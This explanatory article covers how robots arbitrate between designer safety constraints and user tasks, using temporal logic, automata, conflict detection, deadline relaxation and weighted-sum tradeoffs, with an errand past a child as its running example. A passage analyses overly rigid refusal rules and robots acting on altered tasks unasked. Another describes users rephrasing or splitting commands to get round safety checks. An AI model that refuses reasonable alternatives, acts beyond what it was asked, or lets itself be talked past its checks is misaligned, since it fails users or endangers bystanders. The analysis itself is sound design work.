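# How a Robot Should Arbitrate Between Its Designer's Constraints and Its User's Tasks

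## The designer's prohibitions and the user's task

A robot's maker usually builds prohibitions and limits into it before selling it, some by choice and some because the law requires them. The user then gives the robot tasks. Most of the time it can do a task and stay within the limits. When it can't, its software has to decide whether to compromise the task or the limits, by how much, and what to tell the user. One answer appeared in science fiction in 1942. Control engineers, logicians and the builders of robots that run on language models have since developed others, which differ considerably in what they guarantee.

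A *designer constraint* is a prohibition or limit that the maker builds into the robot. A *user task* is a goal that the user gives the robot during operation. Both are *specifications*, meaning precise statements of which behaviours are acceptable or how bad each one is. The two are in *conflict* when no behaviour available to the robot satisfies both, and *arbitration* is the procedure that then selects a behaviour.

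### Two authors, writing at different times

The home robot NEO, which the American firm 1X opened for pre-order in October 2025, takes instructions from both its designer and its owner. Owners assign chores by voice or in an app, but 1X blocks all cooking at first, according to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. An owner who asks for scrambled eggs is therefore blocked by a decision 1X made before the robot left the factory. Owners can also mark rooms that NEO must not enter, and the article notes that the robot will not clean a bathroom its owner has closed to it. The owner can easily resolve that conflict because they gave both instructions and can withdraw either.

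Some designer constraints require a robot to understand more than others do. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) separates limits on physical motion from limits that depend on what an action means. Sensors can check a minimum distance, but enforcing a rule against putting a soft toy on a hot stove requires software that recognises the toy, the stove and the danger of combining them.

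User tasks tend to be shorter and less precise. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care home in 2036 where a resident tells a humanoid robot to run a bath, "nice and toasty". Suppose the maker has set a limit on the water temperature. The resident has never read that limit or met the engineer who wrote it, and "toasty" doesn't specify a temperature.

Even a careful maker cannot, in general, find all such clashes before the sale, because a clash may arise only when a particular constraint, task and situation combine. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Singapore's driving handbooks. One handbook advises drivers to leave a gap of one metre when they pass a parked vehicle, and another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. The two rules conflict only when a vehicle is parked beside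 a double white line in a lane too narrow for two cars and the gap.

The user is no better placed, since she often sees less of the robot than its designer did. Schermerhorn and Scheutz's *Using Logic to Handle Conflicts between System, Component, and Infrastructure Goals* describes a patrol robot with a built-in behaviour that sets off a siren when it detects an intruder. The operator, in a control room, orders the robot to listen for the direction in which the intruder fled, but the siren drowns out the footsteps. She hears the robot's speech through a computer, without the background noise, so she does not know that the siren is on and may conclude from the lack of footsteps that the alarm was false.

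In a test, researchers can remove this problem by declaring their description of the setting complete. *CATWAY* (2026), a study of robots that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it, does this after listing ten numbered safety rules and 18 named locations for each setting. Every instruction can then be classified as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. A robot in a household has no such guarantee of completeness. Butler Lampson's *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) warns that specifications are usually incomplete, and nobody can prove that a specification matches what its author wanted, because there is nothing to check it against.

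### Asimov's order

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which first appeared together in his story "Runaround", are the best-known proposal for ranking a robot's instructions. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

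As a method of arbitration, this puts one designer constraint (no harm to people) above the user's task, and the task above the robot's upkeep. Control engineers use hierarchies with the same structure. In *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control*, Arnström and Garofalo (2025) list safety, then efficiency, then durability as a common hierarchy, and regard it as a generalisation of Asimov's.

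Asimov's Laws fit conflicts between designer and user less well than their fame suggests. Skillicorn, Billingsley and Williams observe in *The Design Space of Social Robots* (2018) that the Laws take no account of who owns the robot. A burglar's order therefore counts as much as the householder's. Only preventing harm outranks an order, so unless 1X's ban on cooking counted as a rule against harm, the robot would have to cook whenever its owner told it to. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) disputes the idea of a single fixed ranking. The user's safety may come first in a medical emergency, and the safety of bystanders may come first elsewhere. When a rescue robot can reach survivors in a collapsed building, its own working condition, which Asimov ranked last, may matter most.

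The Laws also have no degrees. If every available option harms somebody, they contain nothing to separate a bruise from a broken leg.

### Describing and scoring behaviour

To supply the missing degrees, we can score a *trajectory*, the whole course of events that results from what the robot does, including how people and objects move. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, who wrote specifications for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy, include every agent in the environment in the trajectory (*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, 2019). The same choice makes sense in a home, where the distance between a robot and a child depends on the child's steps as much as on the robot's.

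A *violation measure* assigns each trajectory a number, which is zero for full compliance and higher for worse breaches. Censi and colleagues use a speed limit of 45 km/h to show why the measure should reflect severity. Suppose the score is 0 for a car that always stays below the limit and 1 for any other. A car that has to exceed the limit for one second then gets the same score if it exceeds it for an hour. If the score is the time spent above the limit, the car can lower its score by getting back under the limit sooner. If the designer multiplies that time by how far the car's highest speed exceeds the limit, the car can also lower its score by keeping the excess small.

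The choice of measure can change which trajectory looks worse. For a constraint of the form *g* ≤ 0, Arnström and Garofalo square the overshoot. If a robot must keep 0.5 m away from a child and *d* is the distance in metres, the overshoot is 0.5 − *d*, and the violation, leaving out any weights, is max(0, 0.5 − *d*)². The violation is 0.01 at 0.4 m and sixteen times as much, 0.16, at 0.1 m. Under a measure that only counts seconds inside the half-metre, the two distances count equally.

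Many rules concern order and time, and for these engineers use *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about how things unfold. Its formulas apply to a sequence of states, each labelled with the simple facts that hold in it, such as "in zone" or "delivered". Three operators do most of the work:

- "Always not in zone", written □¬zone, is true if the robot is outside the zone at every step.
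- "Eventually delivered", written ◇delivered, is true if at some step the robot has delivered the item.
- "Holding until delivered" is true if the robot holds the item at every step before the delivery, and the delivery does come.

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues use the same way of specifying a car in the DARPA Urban Challenge, an American competition for driverless cars. They use "always" for the bans on collision and speeding and "eventually" for the checkpoint that the car has to reach.

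An *automaton* is a finite machine that reads events one by one and tracks whether such a formula is met or broken. The automaton for "always not in zone" needs only two states, clean and broken. It starts in clean, moves to broken at the first step inside the zone, and stays there. For "eventually delivered", the states are pending and done. The number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Engineers then pair the automaton with a model of the robot, so that each combined state records both the robot's location and the formula's status. An automaton of this kind tracks only whether the formula is met or broken, so engineers need the violation measure to determine how large a violation is.

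A *Markov decision process* models choice under uncertainty. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the robot can take in each state, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include whatever matters about the past, such as whether the robot has already picked up the item. Including the automaton's state is a compact way to do this. A solution to the process is a policy, which assigns an action to every state and can produce many possible trajectories, each with its own probability.

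### Prohibitions, goals and standing still

A robot that breaks the prohibition "always not in zone" does so at a particular moment, and nothing it does later can undo the breach. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) states that an unsafe history remains unsafe in all its futures. The goal "eventually delivered" never fails at a particular moment, because the delivery could still come however long the user has waited. Computer scientists call the prohibition a safety property, whether or not anybody could get hurt, and the goal a liveness property. Schermerhorn and Scheutz make a related distinction for robots between maintenance goals, whose conditions the robot must keep true, and achievement goals, whose conditions it must make true.

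Lampson points out that "within two seconds" is strictly a safety property, because two seconds of waiting are enough to violate it. The same is true of "within 60 seconds". Deadlines also create conflicts that would not otherwise exist. Without a deadline, a robot could satisfy both "always not in zone" and "eventually delivered" by waiting for the child to leave or going the long way round.

Lampson adds that code which does nothing satisfies every safety specification. This is nearly true for robots, because most prohibitions concern events that the robot's own motion causes, such as hitting something, entering a forbidden area, spilling or going too fast. A robot that never leaves its charger does none of these. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) calls safety and goals diametrically opposed, because reaching a goal requires motion and safety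 may inhibit it. The study also finds that it is much harder to prove that a robot will reach its goal than that it will stay safe. A proof of arrival has to specify the conditions that make arrival possible, including what other people may do. For example, it may allow someone to cross the robot's path but not to trap it in a corner.

A robot cannot always obey its designer's prohibitions by standing still. If a child walks up to a parked robot, a rule about distance is broken even though the robot has not moved. Asimov's First Law deliberately addresses this by also forbidding a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Stopping can also be dangerous. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a driverless car whose safety system slowed it in a sharp turn. At low speed, the steering controller limited the turn further to protect the steering gear, and the two systems together could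 leave the car stuttering in the middle of an intersection.

### One errand, three options

Suppose a user tells a home robot to bring an item within 60 seconds. The maker forbids the robot to come within 0.5 m of a child, and a child is sitting on the direct route. *COMMET* (2025), a system for home robots whose chores conflict with other people, calls this a human occupancy conflict. The deadline is tight for current robots. In an early press trial, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a fridge while a person steered it remotely.

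The robot has three options. Route A passes close to the child and arrives on time. Route B goes around the child and arrives 30 seconds late. Option C is for the robot to stay where it is. We assume for now that the child does not move and the robot's estimates are exact.

| Option | Time within 0.5 m of the child | Lateness |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 4 s | 0 s |
| Route B | 0 s | 30 s |
| Option C (stay put) | 0 s | 600 s |

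Route A violates the designer's constraint, while route B and option C miss the deadline. Yes-or-no scores would be the same for B and C, and only the graded measure distinguishes a late delivery from no delivery.

The 600 seconds assigned to a refusal are a convention, because an item that never arrives is infinitely late and neither the maker's rule nor the user's order sets a finite value. Both columns are in seconds, but a second beside a child is not equivalent to a second of waiting. The order also doesn't specify whether the item is an inhaler or a magazine. *COMMET* therefore adds a three-step emergency level to each conflict, and the robot may compromise more when the level is lower.

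For any method that picks a row from this table, someone has to decide who ranks the rules. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulation set the priorities after public debate, with developers resolving whatever the regulation leaves open. In the siren story, the operator has to choose on the spot.

The method must also handle cases where every option breaks a rule. Censi and colleagues drop the notion of infeasibility because a moving car will do something even when all its options are terrible, and it should choose the least terrible one. A home robot can stop and ask more often than a car can, but time passes while it waits for an answer.

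The method must also be able to compare a certain 4 seconds with a small risk of a longer time, because the child by route B might get up and wander into the robot's path. If that happens one time in twenty, the zero in that row is only the most likely outcome.

Finally, a user who receives the item half a minute late, with no explanation, cannot learn whether a safety rule or a slow motor caused the delay, so she will probably give the same order again tomorrow.

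## Detecting a conflict and reporting it to the user

Before a robot can explain a late delivery, its software has to establish that no route satisfies both the user's deadline and the maker's distance rule. It can check for this while engineers are designing the robot, when the user gives the command, or while the robot is carrying it out. Checking earlier leaves more time to fix the problem, but later checks use better information because the sensors have by then registered who is sitting where and which parts have failed.

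### Design, command and execution

Engineers can't foresee every clash with a user's task when designing a robot, but they can look for built-in rules that contradict each other. In *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, Jones, Wray and Laird (2025) consider this approach workable.

When the user gives an instruction, software can compare it with what the robot already has stored. *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference* (Koay, Webster and colleagues, 2021) describes such a check for a Care-O-bot 3, a mobile service robot with an arm. The robot was in a house near the University of Hertfordshire that had more than 60 sensors. Users can teach this robot new behaviours. Each behaviour *b* has a set of preconditions P(*b*), some actions and a priority π(*b*). When the preconditions of several behaviours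 hold at once, the robot runs the one with the highest priority. Behaviour *b*₁ overrides *b*₂ if P(*b*₁) ⊆ P(*b*₂) and π(*b*₁) > π(*b*₂). The preconditions of *b*₁ then hold whenever those of *b*₂ do, so the robot never runs *b*₂.

Suppose the robot has a behaviour with priority 30 that sends it to the kitchen whenever the fridge door is open. A user adds another with priority 10: if the fridge door is open and someone is on the sofa, go to the sofa and report the open door. The new behaviour will never run, because whenever its preconditions are met, so are those of the higher-priority behaviour. If the two priorities were equal, it might or might not run, which Koay and colleagues call interference. Comparing preconditions is quick, and they preferred it to a more thorough search because the results of such a search are hard to explain to users. But the comparison covers only preconditions,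 so it would not reveal that the way to the user's chair leads past a child.

Some conflicts arise only after the user has given an order. In an experiment by Schermerhorn and Scheutz, an operator told a search robot to go to the end of a dark hallway, keep its lights off and try to report wounded people. The robot had an infrared camera, so the orders were compatible. The experimenter then sabotaged that camera, and the software switched to an ordinary one, which needs light. At the next doorway, the robot reported that it needed a light but had orders to keep its lights off, and asked what to do. The operator cancelled the lights-off order.

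The software could have reported the problem as soon as the camera failed, but Schermerhorn and Scheutz had it wait to ask until the robot needed the light. A busy operator should not have to answer questions about problems that may never matter. With a 60-second deadline, however, a robot that reports the conflict only when it reaches the child has lost the time it needed for the detour.

*COMMET*, the home-robot system described earlier, checks camera images and background speech for conflicts while carrying out a task. It compares the scene with stored examples and passes doubtful cases to a fine-tuned vision-language model. In tests, its best version correctly classified 95% of normal scenes but only 77% of scenes with a conflict. If one scene in ten contained a conflict, then in 1,000 scenes the system would correctly classify 77 of the 100 conflicts and raise 45 false alarms, so roughly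 a third of its alarms would be false.

The system is also slow. It takes 1.8 seconds on average to make a decision, and a robot moving at half a metre per second travels 0.9 m in that time. Because the system reports a conflict only when a person or object is within about a metre, the maker also needs a distance sensor that reacts much faster to keep a robot 0.5 m away from a child.

### The check, step by step

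*On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata* (Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan, 2014) describes a check that can prove a conflict, at least for a given model of the robot. Software translates the specifications into automata, combines these with a model of the robot's possible moves, and searches the combination for an accepted run, meaning a sequence of states that satisfies every specification. If it finds none, the specifications conflict.

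For the errand, we can divide time into 30-second steps. The clean-or-broken automaton from before can track the maker's rule. Its zone is the half-metre around the child, and any moment inside it counts as a breach. The deadline automaton needs a third state, late, besides pending and done. It moves to late if the robot has not delivered the item within two steps, and it needs two versions of pending to count those steps. The model of the robot contains the starting point, a place beside the child, two places on the detour and the user's chair. Route A takes two steps and route B takes three.

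The three options pass through these combined states:

| Option | After 30 s | After 60 s | After 90 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | beside the child: broken, pending | at the chair: broken, done | at the chair: broken, done |
| Route B | on the detour: clean, pending | on the detour: clean, late | at the chair: clean, late |
| Option C | at the start: clean, pending | at the start: clean, late | at the start: clean, late |

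None of these runs is accepted, because an accepted run has to end in both clean and done. The search also covers combinations, such as waiting for one step and then taking route A, but the robot arrives even later with those.

The combination grows quickly because its size is the product of the sizes of its parts. In a small example from Kim and colleagues, two objects and three locations produce 36 combined states and 240 transitions. For tasks with no last step, such as patrolling a building, the software looks for a loop that the robot can reach and repeat forever, and that passes through an accepting state each time. Kim and colleagues call this search an easy algorithmic problem.

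Getting the model right and explaining the result are harder. In another of their examples, a fast robot follows its planned path only approximately, so the planner enlarges the forbidden areas to leave a margin for error. The larger areas block a passage that is open on the user's map, so she sees a route but has no way of knowing why the robot can't take it.

### Kinds of conflict

The same method distinguishes specifications that contradict each other from specifications that this robot can't satisfy together in this place. Engineers can combine the two automata without the model of the robot. If no sequence of events satisfies both specifications, they contradict each other, and no robot in any house could satisfy them. "Never enter the bathroom" and "mop the bathroom floor from inside" are an example. The distance rule and the 60-second deadline don't contradict each other, because a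 faster robot or an empty room would satisfy both.

Kim and colleagues' example with two objects shows how easily the two cases can be confused. One requirement is that object 2 should be in location 3 after object 1 is there. The other is that object 1 should stay out of location 3 until object 2 moves in. The logic allows both requirements to be met, though they look contradictory, because the objects can arrive at the same instant. They conflict only because the model lets one object move at a time.

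The search as described assumes that the robot chooses every transition, which fails when other people move too. Suppose the user allows 90 seconds, but one time in twenty the child beside route B gets up and blocks the way. The robot can still deliver on time and keep its distance in some runs, so a plain search reports no conflict. A search for a plan that works whatever the child does finds none and reports a conflict. With a Markov decision process, software can calculate that route B satisfies both specifications with probability 0.95, but somebody then has to decide whether that is high enough.

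Jones and colleagues arrive at similar divisions by asking which kind of knowledge is inadequate for choosing a compliant action:

| Main type | Subtypes | Instance in a home |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiability: the constraints make contradictory demands | Infeasibility (direct contradiction); incommensurability (no common unit of measure) | Mopping a bathroom that the robot must never enter |
| Mutual exclusivity: the constraints are coherent, but no available action satisfies all of them | Contention for time, space or another resource; causal preclusion (satisfying one constraint makes another impossible) | Delivering within 60 seconds without passing close to the child |
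| Uncertainty: missing knowledge causes or worsens the conflict | Epistemic (facts the robot lacks); probabilistic (chance events) | Planning a route past a child who may get up |

The siren that drowned out an intruder's footsteps is a case of causal preclusion. A situation can belong to several types. The errand, for example, involves both contention for time and two incommensurable violation measures.

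Identifying the type of conflict is useful because the remedies differ. A longer deadline helps with contention for time but not with a contradiction. Looking again may show whether a figure on the floor is a child or a large doll, but it can't show what a child will do next. Ranking the rules fails when one rule requires competing actions, as in the naval simulations by Jones and colleagues, where one ship can respond to only one of four pirate attacks.

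### Finding the requirements to blame

A robot may have dozens of rules, and a user who learns only that no accepted run exists can't tell which of them cause the conflict. Software can narrow the list to a smallest conflicting subset, which is a group of requirements that conflict together but stop conflicting if any one is removed.

A simple way to find a minimal set of conflicting requirements is to leave out one requirement at a time and repeat the check. Suppose the robot has to keep 0.5 m from the child, deliver within 60 seconds, stay out of the bathroom and hold the item upright. The conflict remains without the bathroom rule, so the software discards that rule, and it then discards the upright rule for the same reason. Leaving out the distance rule makes route A acceptable, and leaving out the deadline makes route B acceptable, so the software puts each one back after its check.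 After four checks, the robot can report that the distance rule and the deadline conflict.

If the list contains several separate conflicts, this procedure finds only one, and the order of removal determines which. It also leaves out facts about the robot and the room. A complete explanation of the conflict in the errand would mention that the robot is slow and that the child is sitting on the direct route.

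The conflict still has to be repaired after the culprits are found. In motion planning, the corresponding problem is called minimal constraint removal. Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) explain in *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* that it arises when obstacles leave no feasible path, and that the aim is to make a path feasible again by removing as few obstacles as possible. In the errand, removing either of the two culprits would be enough. If there were a second, unrelated conflict, the repair would have to remove something from that one as well.

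### The smallest change to the task

Resolving a conflict usually doesn't require removing a whole requirement. Kim and colleagues look for the smallest revision within the automaton. Each transition carries conditions such as "delivered" or "not near the child", and a revision deletes some of them. The distance between the original and revised specifications is the number of deleted conditions. The software labels each blocked move in the combined model with the conditions that would have to be deleted to allow it, then searches for an accepted run that needs the fewest deletions.

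This resembles finding the shortest path on a map, except that a deletion counts only once however often the run uses it, so a path's total is not the sum of its steps. Kim and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Their faster method, adapted from Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, returned the best answer in most of their experiments, but they also construct cases in which it fails.

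Counting deletions ignores how important each condition is. Deleting "not near the child" counts as only one deletion, and it would let the robot complete the errand by taking route A. *Revision of Specification Automata under Quantitative Preferences* (2014) addresses part of this problem by including the user's preferences in the revision. Those preferences are not enough to resolve a conflict between maker and user, because the user might prefer route A. To preserve the maker's rule, the software must keep all of the rule's conditions and consider only changes to the task.

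When a task has a deadline, the software can extend the deadline, which is a finer change than deletion. Vasile, Aksaray and Belta (2016), in *Time Window Temporal Logic*, write a task φ that the robot has to complete between times *a* and *b* as [φ]^[*a*, *b*]. They relax it to [φ]^[*a*, *b* + τ] and look for the smallest τ that works. For the errand, [delivered]^[0, 60] becomes [delivered]^[0, 60 + τ]. With the distance rule intact, the smallest workable τ is 30, so the revised task is to deliver the item within 90 seconds. Vasile and colleagues build one automaton that represents all the possible extensions, so the software does not have to repeat the check for 61 seconds, 62 seconds and so on.

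With several deadlines, someone has to decide what "smallest" means. Vasile and colleagues minimise the longest delay, whereas *Automata-based Optimal Planning with Relaxed Specifications* (2021) minimises the sum of the delays. Suppose a robot serves two residents, and one plan delays each of them by 30 seconds while another delays only one of them, by 40 seconds. Minimising the longest delay selects the first plan (30 seconds against 40), and minimising the sum selects the second (40 seconds against 60).

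The robot could also stop short of its destination instead of taking longer. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) contrasts a longer interval with this spatial relaxation, in which the robot gets as close as it can in the time allowed. In the errand, it might put the item down in the doorway after 60 seconds. The same study relaxes "always" by shortening the period in which the condition must hold. Applied to the maker's rule, that would mean keeping away from the child except for 4 seconds, which is route A again.

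Only the user knows whether she would rather have the item at her chair in 90 seconds or in the doorway in 60. Wilde and colleagues let users make such choices by comparing routes. Their participants drew traffic rules for robots on a map of an industrial facility. The software then showed them pairs of routes, some of which saved time by breaking a rule, and inferred from their choices how much each rule mattered to them. Nearly all participants accepted some alternatives to the rules they had drawn. Within 20 choices, the revised rules improved the robot's performance by 14% on average. People evidently find it hard to judge in advance how much their own constraints will reduce the robot's performance, which is a good reason for the robot to state the reduction when it proposes a change.

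### Comply, ask, propose or refuse

The robot can use the results of these checks to choose its reply. If an accepted run exists, it can comply. If a missing fact would settle the matter, it should ask, preferably while it is still on the stretch that routes A and B share, so that asking causes no delay. If a small change to the task would remove the conflict, it can propose the change. Here it would offer to deliver in 90 seconds and explain that it has to keep away from the child. If the maker forbids the very thing the user wants, as when an owner asks NEO for scrambled eggs, a change such as a later deadline won't help, and the robot should refuse and give the reason.

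The robot can also speak to the person in the way. If the child moves over, route A no longer breaks the rule. *COMMET* includes speaking to the person among the robot's options when someone occupies a space it needs, along with waiting, finding another place or object, and informing the user. In *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021) drew on the psychology of negotiation and cooperation to develop fifteen ways for a robot to assert itself. They then tested in two online experiments whether people found these strategies acceptable and complied with them.

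Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz proposed a condition for outright refusal in *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (2015). As Jones and colleagues summarise it, the robot simulates the outcome of a command from its current state and rejects the command if it implies impermissible actions. The robot could therefore accept an order to fetch tea when the corridor is empty and reject the same order when a child is sitting there. Jones and colleagues object that the refusal rule is absolute and that the robot has no other response to a conflict. It would reject the 60-second errand without offering the 90-second one.

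Users seem to want the offer. Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, gave 162 people in the United States written stories about a home robot that could not carry out a request. In one story, a user wants the groceries on the kitchen counter, but someone else has told the robot to keep off the counter because of wet paint, so it puts them on the table. There were six stories, with 27 readers each. Every reader saw four versions of one story in random order and gave an opinion on each:

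| Version | Action appropriate | Explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| No alternative action, no explanation | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| Alternative action; names the type of conflict | 47.5% | 58% |
| Alternative action; gives the reason for the conflict | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Alternative action; gives the reasons for the conflict and the action | 76.5% | 93.2% |

Trust and satisfaction also differed significantly between the versions (F = 79.59 and F = 103.97, both p < .0001). The last three rows are the most informative because the robot does the same thing in all of them. Better explanations alone raised the share of participants who found its action appropriate from 47.5% to 76.5%. The comparison with the first row is harder to interpret because that robot neither helped nor explained itself. The online study had no version in which the robot declined and gave a good reason, so it can't show that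 people prefer an alternative action to a well-explained refusal.

The stories also had very different results. In one, a robot that could not walk the dogs opened the back door to let them out, and participants called this inappropriate in 65% of responses. They worried about burglars and about the dogs running off. Lee and colleagues followed this up with 24 people who met a physical robot, eight each for scenarios involving safety risks, privacy risks and extra work for the user. Seven of the eight in the safety group considered the risk severe, and five thought the robot should not attempt a repair on its own. The sample is small, but it supports distinguishing between proposing a changed task and carrying it out unasked. Opening an outside door without asking risks much more than taking route B, which risks only a late delivery.

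Warnings can also help when users give a robot lasting instructions. Koay and colleagues had 20 people aged 26 to 69 teach their robot new behaviours. When a new behaviour interfered with an existing one, the system warned them and suggested solutions. The warnings helped participants understand the problem, and their technical background made no significant difference, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 20.

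### Explanations and rephrased commands

One objection to explaining refusals is that users will learn to rephrase a command until the robot complies. For example, if a robot refuses to pass close to a child, the user may then claim that the child is a doll. Lee and colleagues' results give the objection some support. In the two versions with detailed reasons, 24% of the responses said the explanation helped participants understand what the robot could do and how to adapt later requests. One participant planned to ask for the groceries in "the kitchen" next time, so that the robot could choose the spot. That change is harmless, as is asking for delivery in 90 seconds after learning that 60 is impossible. The objection concerns users who rephrase a command to get the forbidden behaviour itself.

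Whether that works depends on what the robot checks. The automata check examines movements, and route A passes within half a metre of the child however the user words the order. A check is easier to defeat if it classifies the wording of a command or relies on the user for facts, such as whether the figure on the floor is a doll. Jones and colleagues argue that a robot should assess the source and reliability of new information before using it. A cautious maker could let the user's statements tighten a safety rule at once, but require the sensors to confirm any statement that would loosen it.

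Users can also split a forbidden task into orders that look harmless one by one. A robot that checks each order separately might put a soft toy on a cold stove and, ten minutes later, turn on the stove. To prevent this, the automaton has to keep its state between orders, and the robot has to recognise both events.

Withholding the reason would make rephrasing harder, but it would leave honest users stuck. When Lee and colleagues' robot named only the type of conflict, 45.8% of responses described the explanation as insufficient. A user who doesn't know that the child is the obstacle can't call the child over. The robot can name the rule and the closest task it can do without disclosing how its detector works, such as the confidence threshold for classifying a figure as a child.

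## Weighing violations against task reward

If the child stays put and the user still wants her item within the minute, the robot has to choose between route A, route B and staying where it is. A common engineering solution is to put both violations on one scale using a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each violation or reward by a weight and adds the products. The robot then takes the option with the best total.

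### One score for the errand

Let *w* be the weight of one second spent within half a metre of the child, and *u* the weight of one second of lateness. An option's penalty is then *w* × (seconds in the zone) + *u* × (seconds late). With *u* = 1, the penalty is 4*w* for route A, 30 for route B and 600 for staying put. The robot therefore takes route A, past the child, whenever *w* is below 7.5.

The weight *w* sets how bad a violation is relative to a delay. If the maker sets *w* = 10, one second beside the child counts the same as ten seconds of waiting.

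| Weights | Route A | Route B | Option C | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 5, *u* = 1 | 20 | 30 | 600 | A |
| *w* = 10, *u* = 1 | 40 | 30 | 600 | B |
| *w* = 10, *u* = 3 | 40 | 90 | 1,800 | A |
| *w* = 30, *u* = 3 | 120 | 90 | 1,800 | B |

If the user triples the urgency *u* while the maker's weight *w* stays at 10, the robot goes back to route A, which passes the child. The choice depends only on *w*/*u*, and the robot takes route A whenever that ratio is below 7.5. The maker fixes *w* before the sale and the user states *u* when using the robot, so the user can determine the route by changing *u* unless something limits it.

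A weight that protects the child in one room may also fail in another. Suppose a locked door blocks route B. At *w* = 10 and *u* = 1, the penalty is 40 for passing the child and 600 for staying put, so the robot passes the child. The maker would need a weight above 150 to prevent this, and that threshold depends on the arbitrary 600 seconds assigned to an item that never arrives.

Weighted sums handle chance easily. If the child beside route B gets up one time in twenty and the robot then spends 10 seconds too close, the expected time in the zone is half a second. Route B's expected weighted sum is then 30 + 0.5*w*, and the threshold rises from 7.5 to about 8.6. Weighted sums also simplify computation. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that fixing the weights turns a Markov decision process with several rewards into an ordinary one, because the weighted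 rewards still add up step by step. Standard algorithms can then find an optimal policy that depends only on the present state.

Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, lead author of the survey with the Singapore driving example, objects to the method in Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*. She argues that engineers can make a robot more cautious by changing a weight, but safety remains one more factor to trade off. She adds that a single number makes it hard to see why the robot made its choice. A maker could partly address this problem by logging each term separately. An investigator would then see that route A scored 40 because the robot expected 4 seconds in the zone at a weight of 10, but still couldn't tell whether 10 was the right weight.

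### How large the weight has to be

One response is to make *w* very large. Under some conditions, this gives the same choices as strict priority, where lateness matters only when options tie on the distance rule.

Suppose that unequal violations differ by at least δ and that no two options differ in lateness by more than *T*. Choosing the option with the larger violation then reduces the lateness penalty by at most *uT* and increases the violation penalty by at least *w*δ. If *w* > *uT*/δ, the robot never gains by violating the rule more than it has to. If it measures violations in whole seconds, δ = 1, and with *T* = 600 and *u* = 1 any weight above 600 is enough. This is far more than 7.5 because the bound also covers routes that nobody has listed. If the robot measures violations in tenths of a second, the bound rises to 6,000.

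Some measures of violation, such as the squared overshoot that Arnström and Garofalo use, can be arbitrarily small. Suppose the robot can cut a corner by entering the zone to a depth of *x* metres, which saves 20*x* seconds and incurs a penalty of *wx*². The penalty minus the time saved is lowest at *x* = 10/*w*, so the robot intrudes by a centimetre at *w* = 1,000 and a millimetre at *w* = 10,000, and no finite weight keeps it out entirely. The maker can avoid this by setting the penalty to *wx* instead, because any weight above 20 then keeps the robot out.

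With several ranked rules, the weights must increase with rank. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) uses a 1983 result by Sherali and Soyster. The lowest-ranked objective gets a weight of 1, the next *b*, the next *b*², and so on. If a best option exists under the strict order, that option also has the best weighted sum for every *b* above some threshold. The example of the robot that cuts corners shows why this result needs a condition such as a finite list of options.

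No fixed weight is large enough if the user can raise the urgency without limit. For any *w* the maker chooses, the user can make the robot take route A by raising *u* above *w*/7.5. A weight of one million fails when *u* is 133,334. The maker can prevent this by capping the urgency. If the robot accepts levels from 1 to 5, a weight above 37.5 is enough for the errand, and a weight above 3,000 satisfies the general bound. The drawback is that an inhaler can never count for more than five times as much as a magazine.

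Small probabilities cause the same difficulty as small violations. Suppose a shortcut saves 30 seconds but carries a probability *p* of spending 4 seconds in the zone. A robot with *u* = 1 takes it whenever 4*pw* is below 30, so for any fixed *w*, it takes the shortcut if *p* is small enough. A robot that gave the constraint strict priority would reject the shortcut at every *p* above zero. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which no single reward number can represent such preferences, and the robot needs an ordered list of utilities instead.

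### Speedy at the selenium pool

*Runaround* (Asimov, 1942) describes a robot caught between two conflicting rules. The engineers Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan are on Mercury and need selenium for their life support. Donovan sends the robot Speedy to fetch some from a pool, but words the order casually. Because Speedy was expensive, his makers had strengthened the Third Law, which requires a robot to protect itself. Speedy approaches the pool to obey the order, retreats from a danger near it to protect himself, and ends up running in circles. The study guide LitCharts describes his path as the set of points where both rules motivate him equally.

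Suppose the order pulls Speedy toward the selenium with a constant strength *u*, and the danger pushes him away with a strength of *w*/*d* at distance *d*. The two balance at *d* = *w*/*u*, which is the radius of his circle. A stronger self-protection law widens the circle and a more emphatic order shrinks it, but neither gets the selenium back to the engineers. When they try to drive Speedy home by putting oxalic acid, which can destroy him, in his way, he settles into a new equilibrium. Powell finally walks out into the lethal heat, and the First Law, which forbids letting a human come to harm, overrides both forces.

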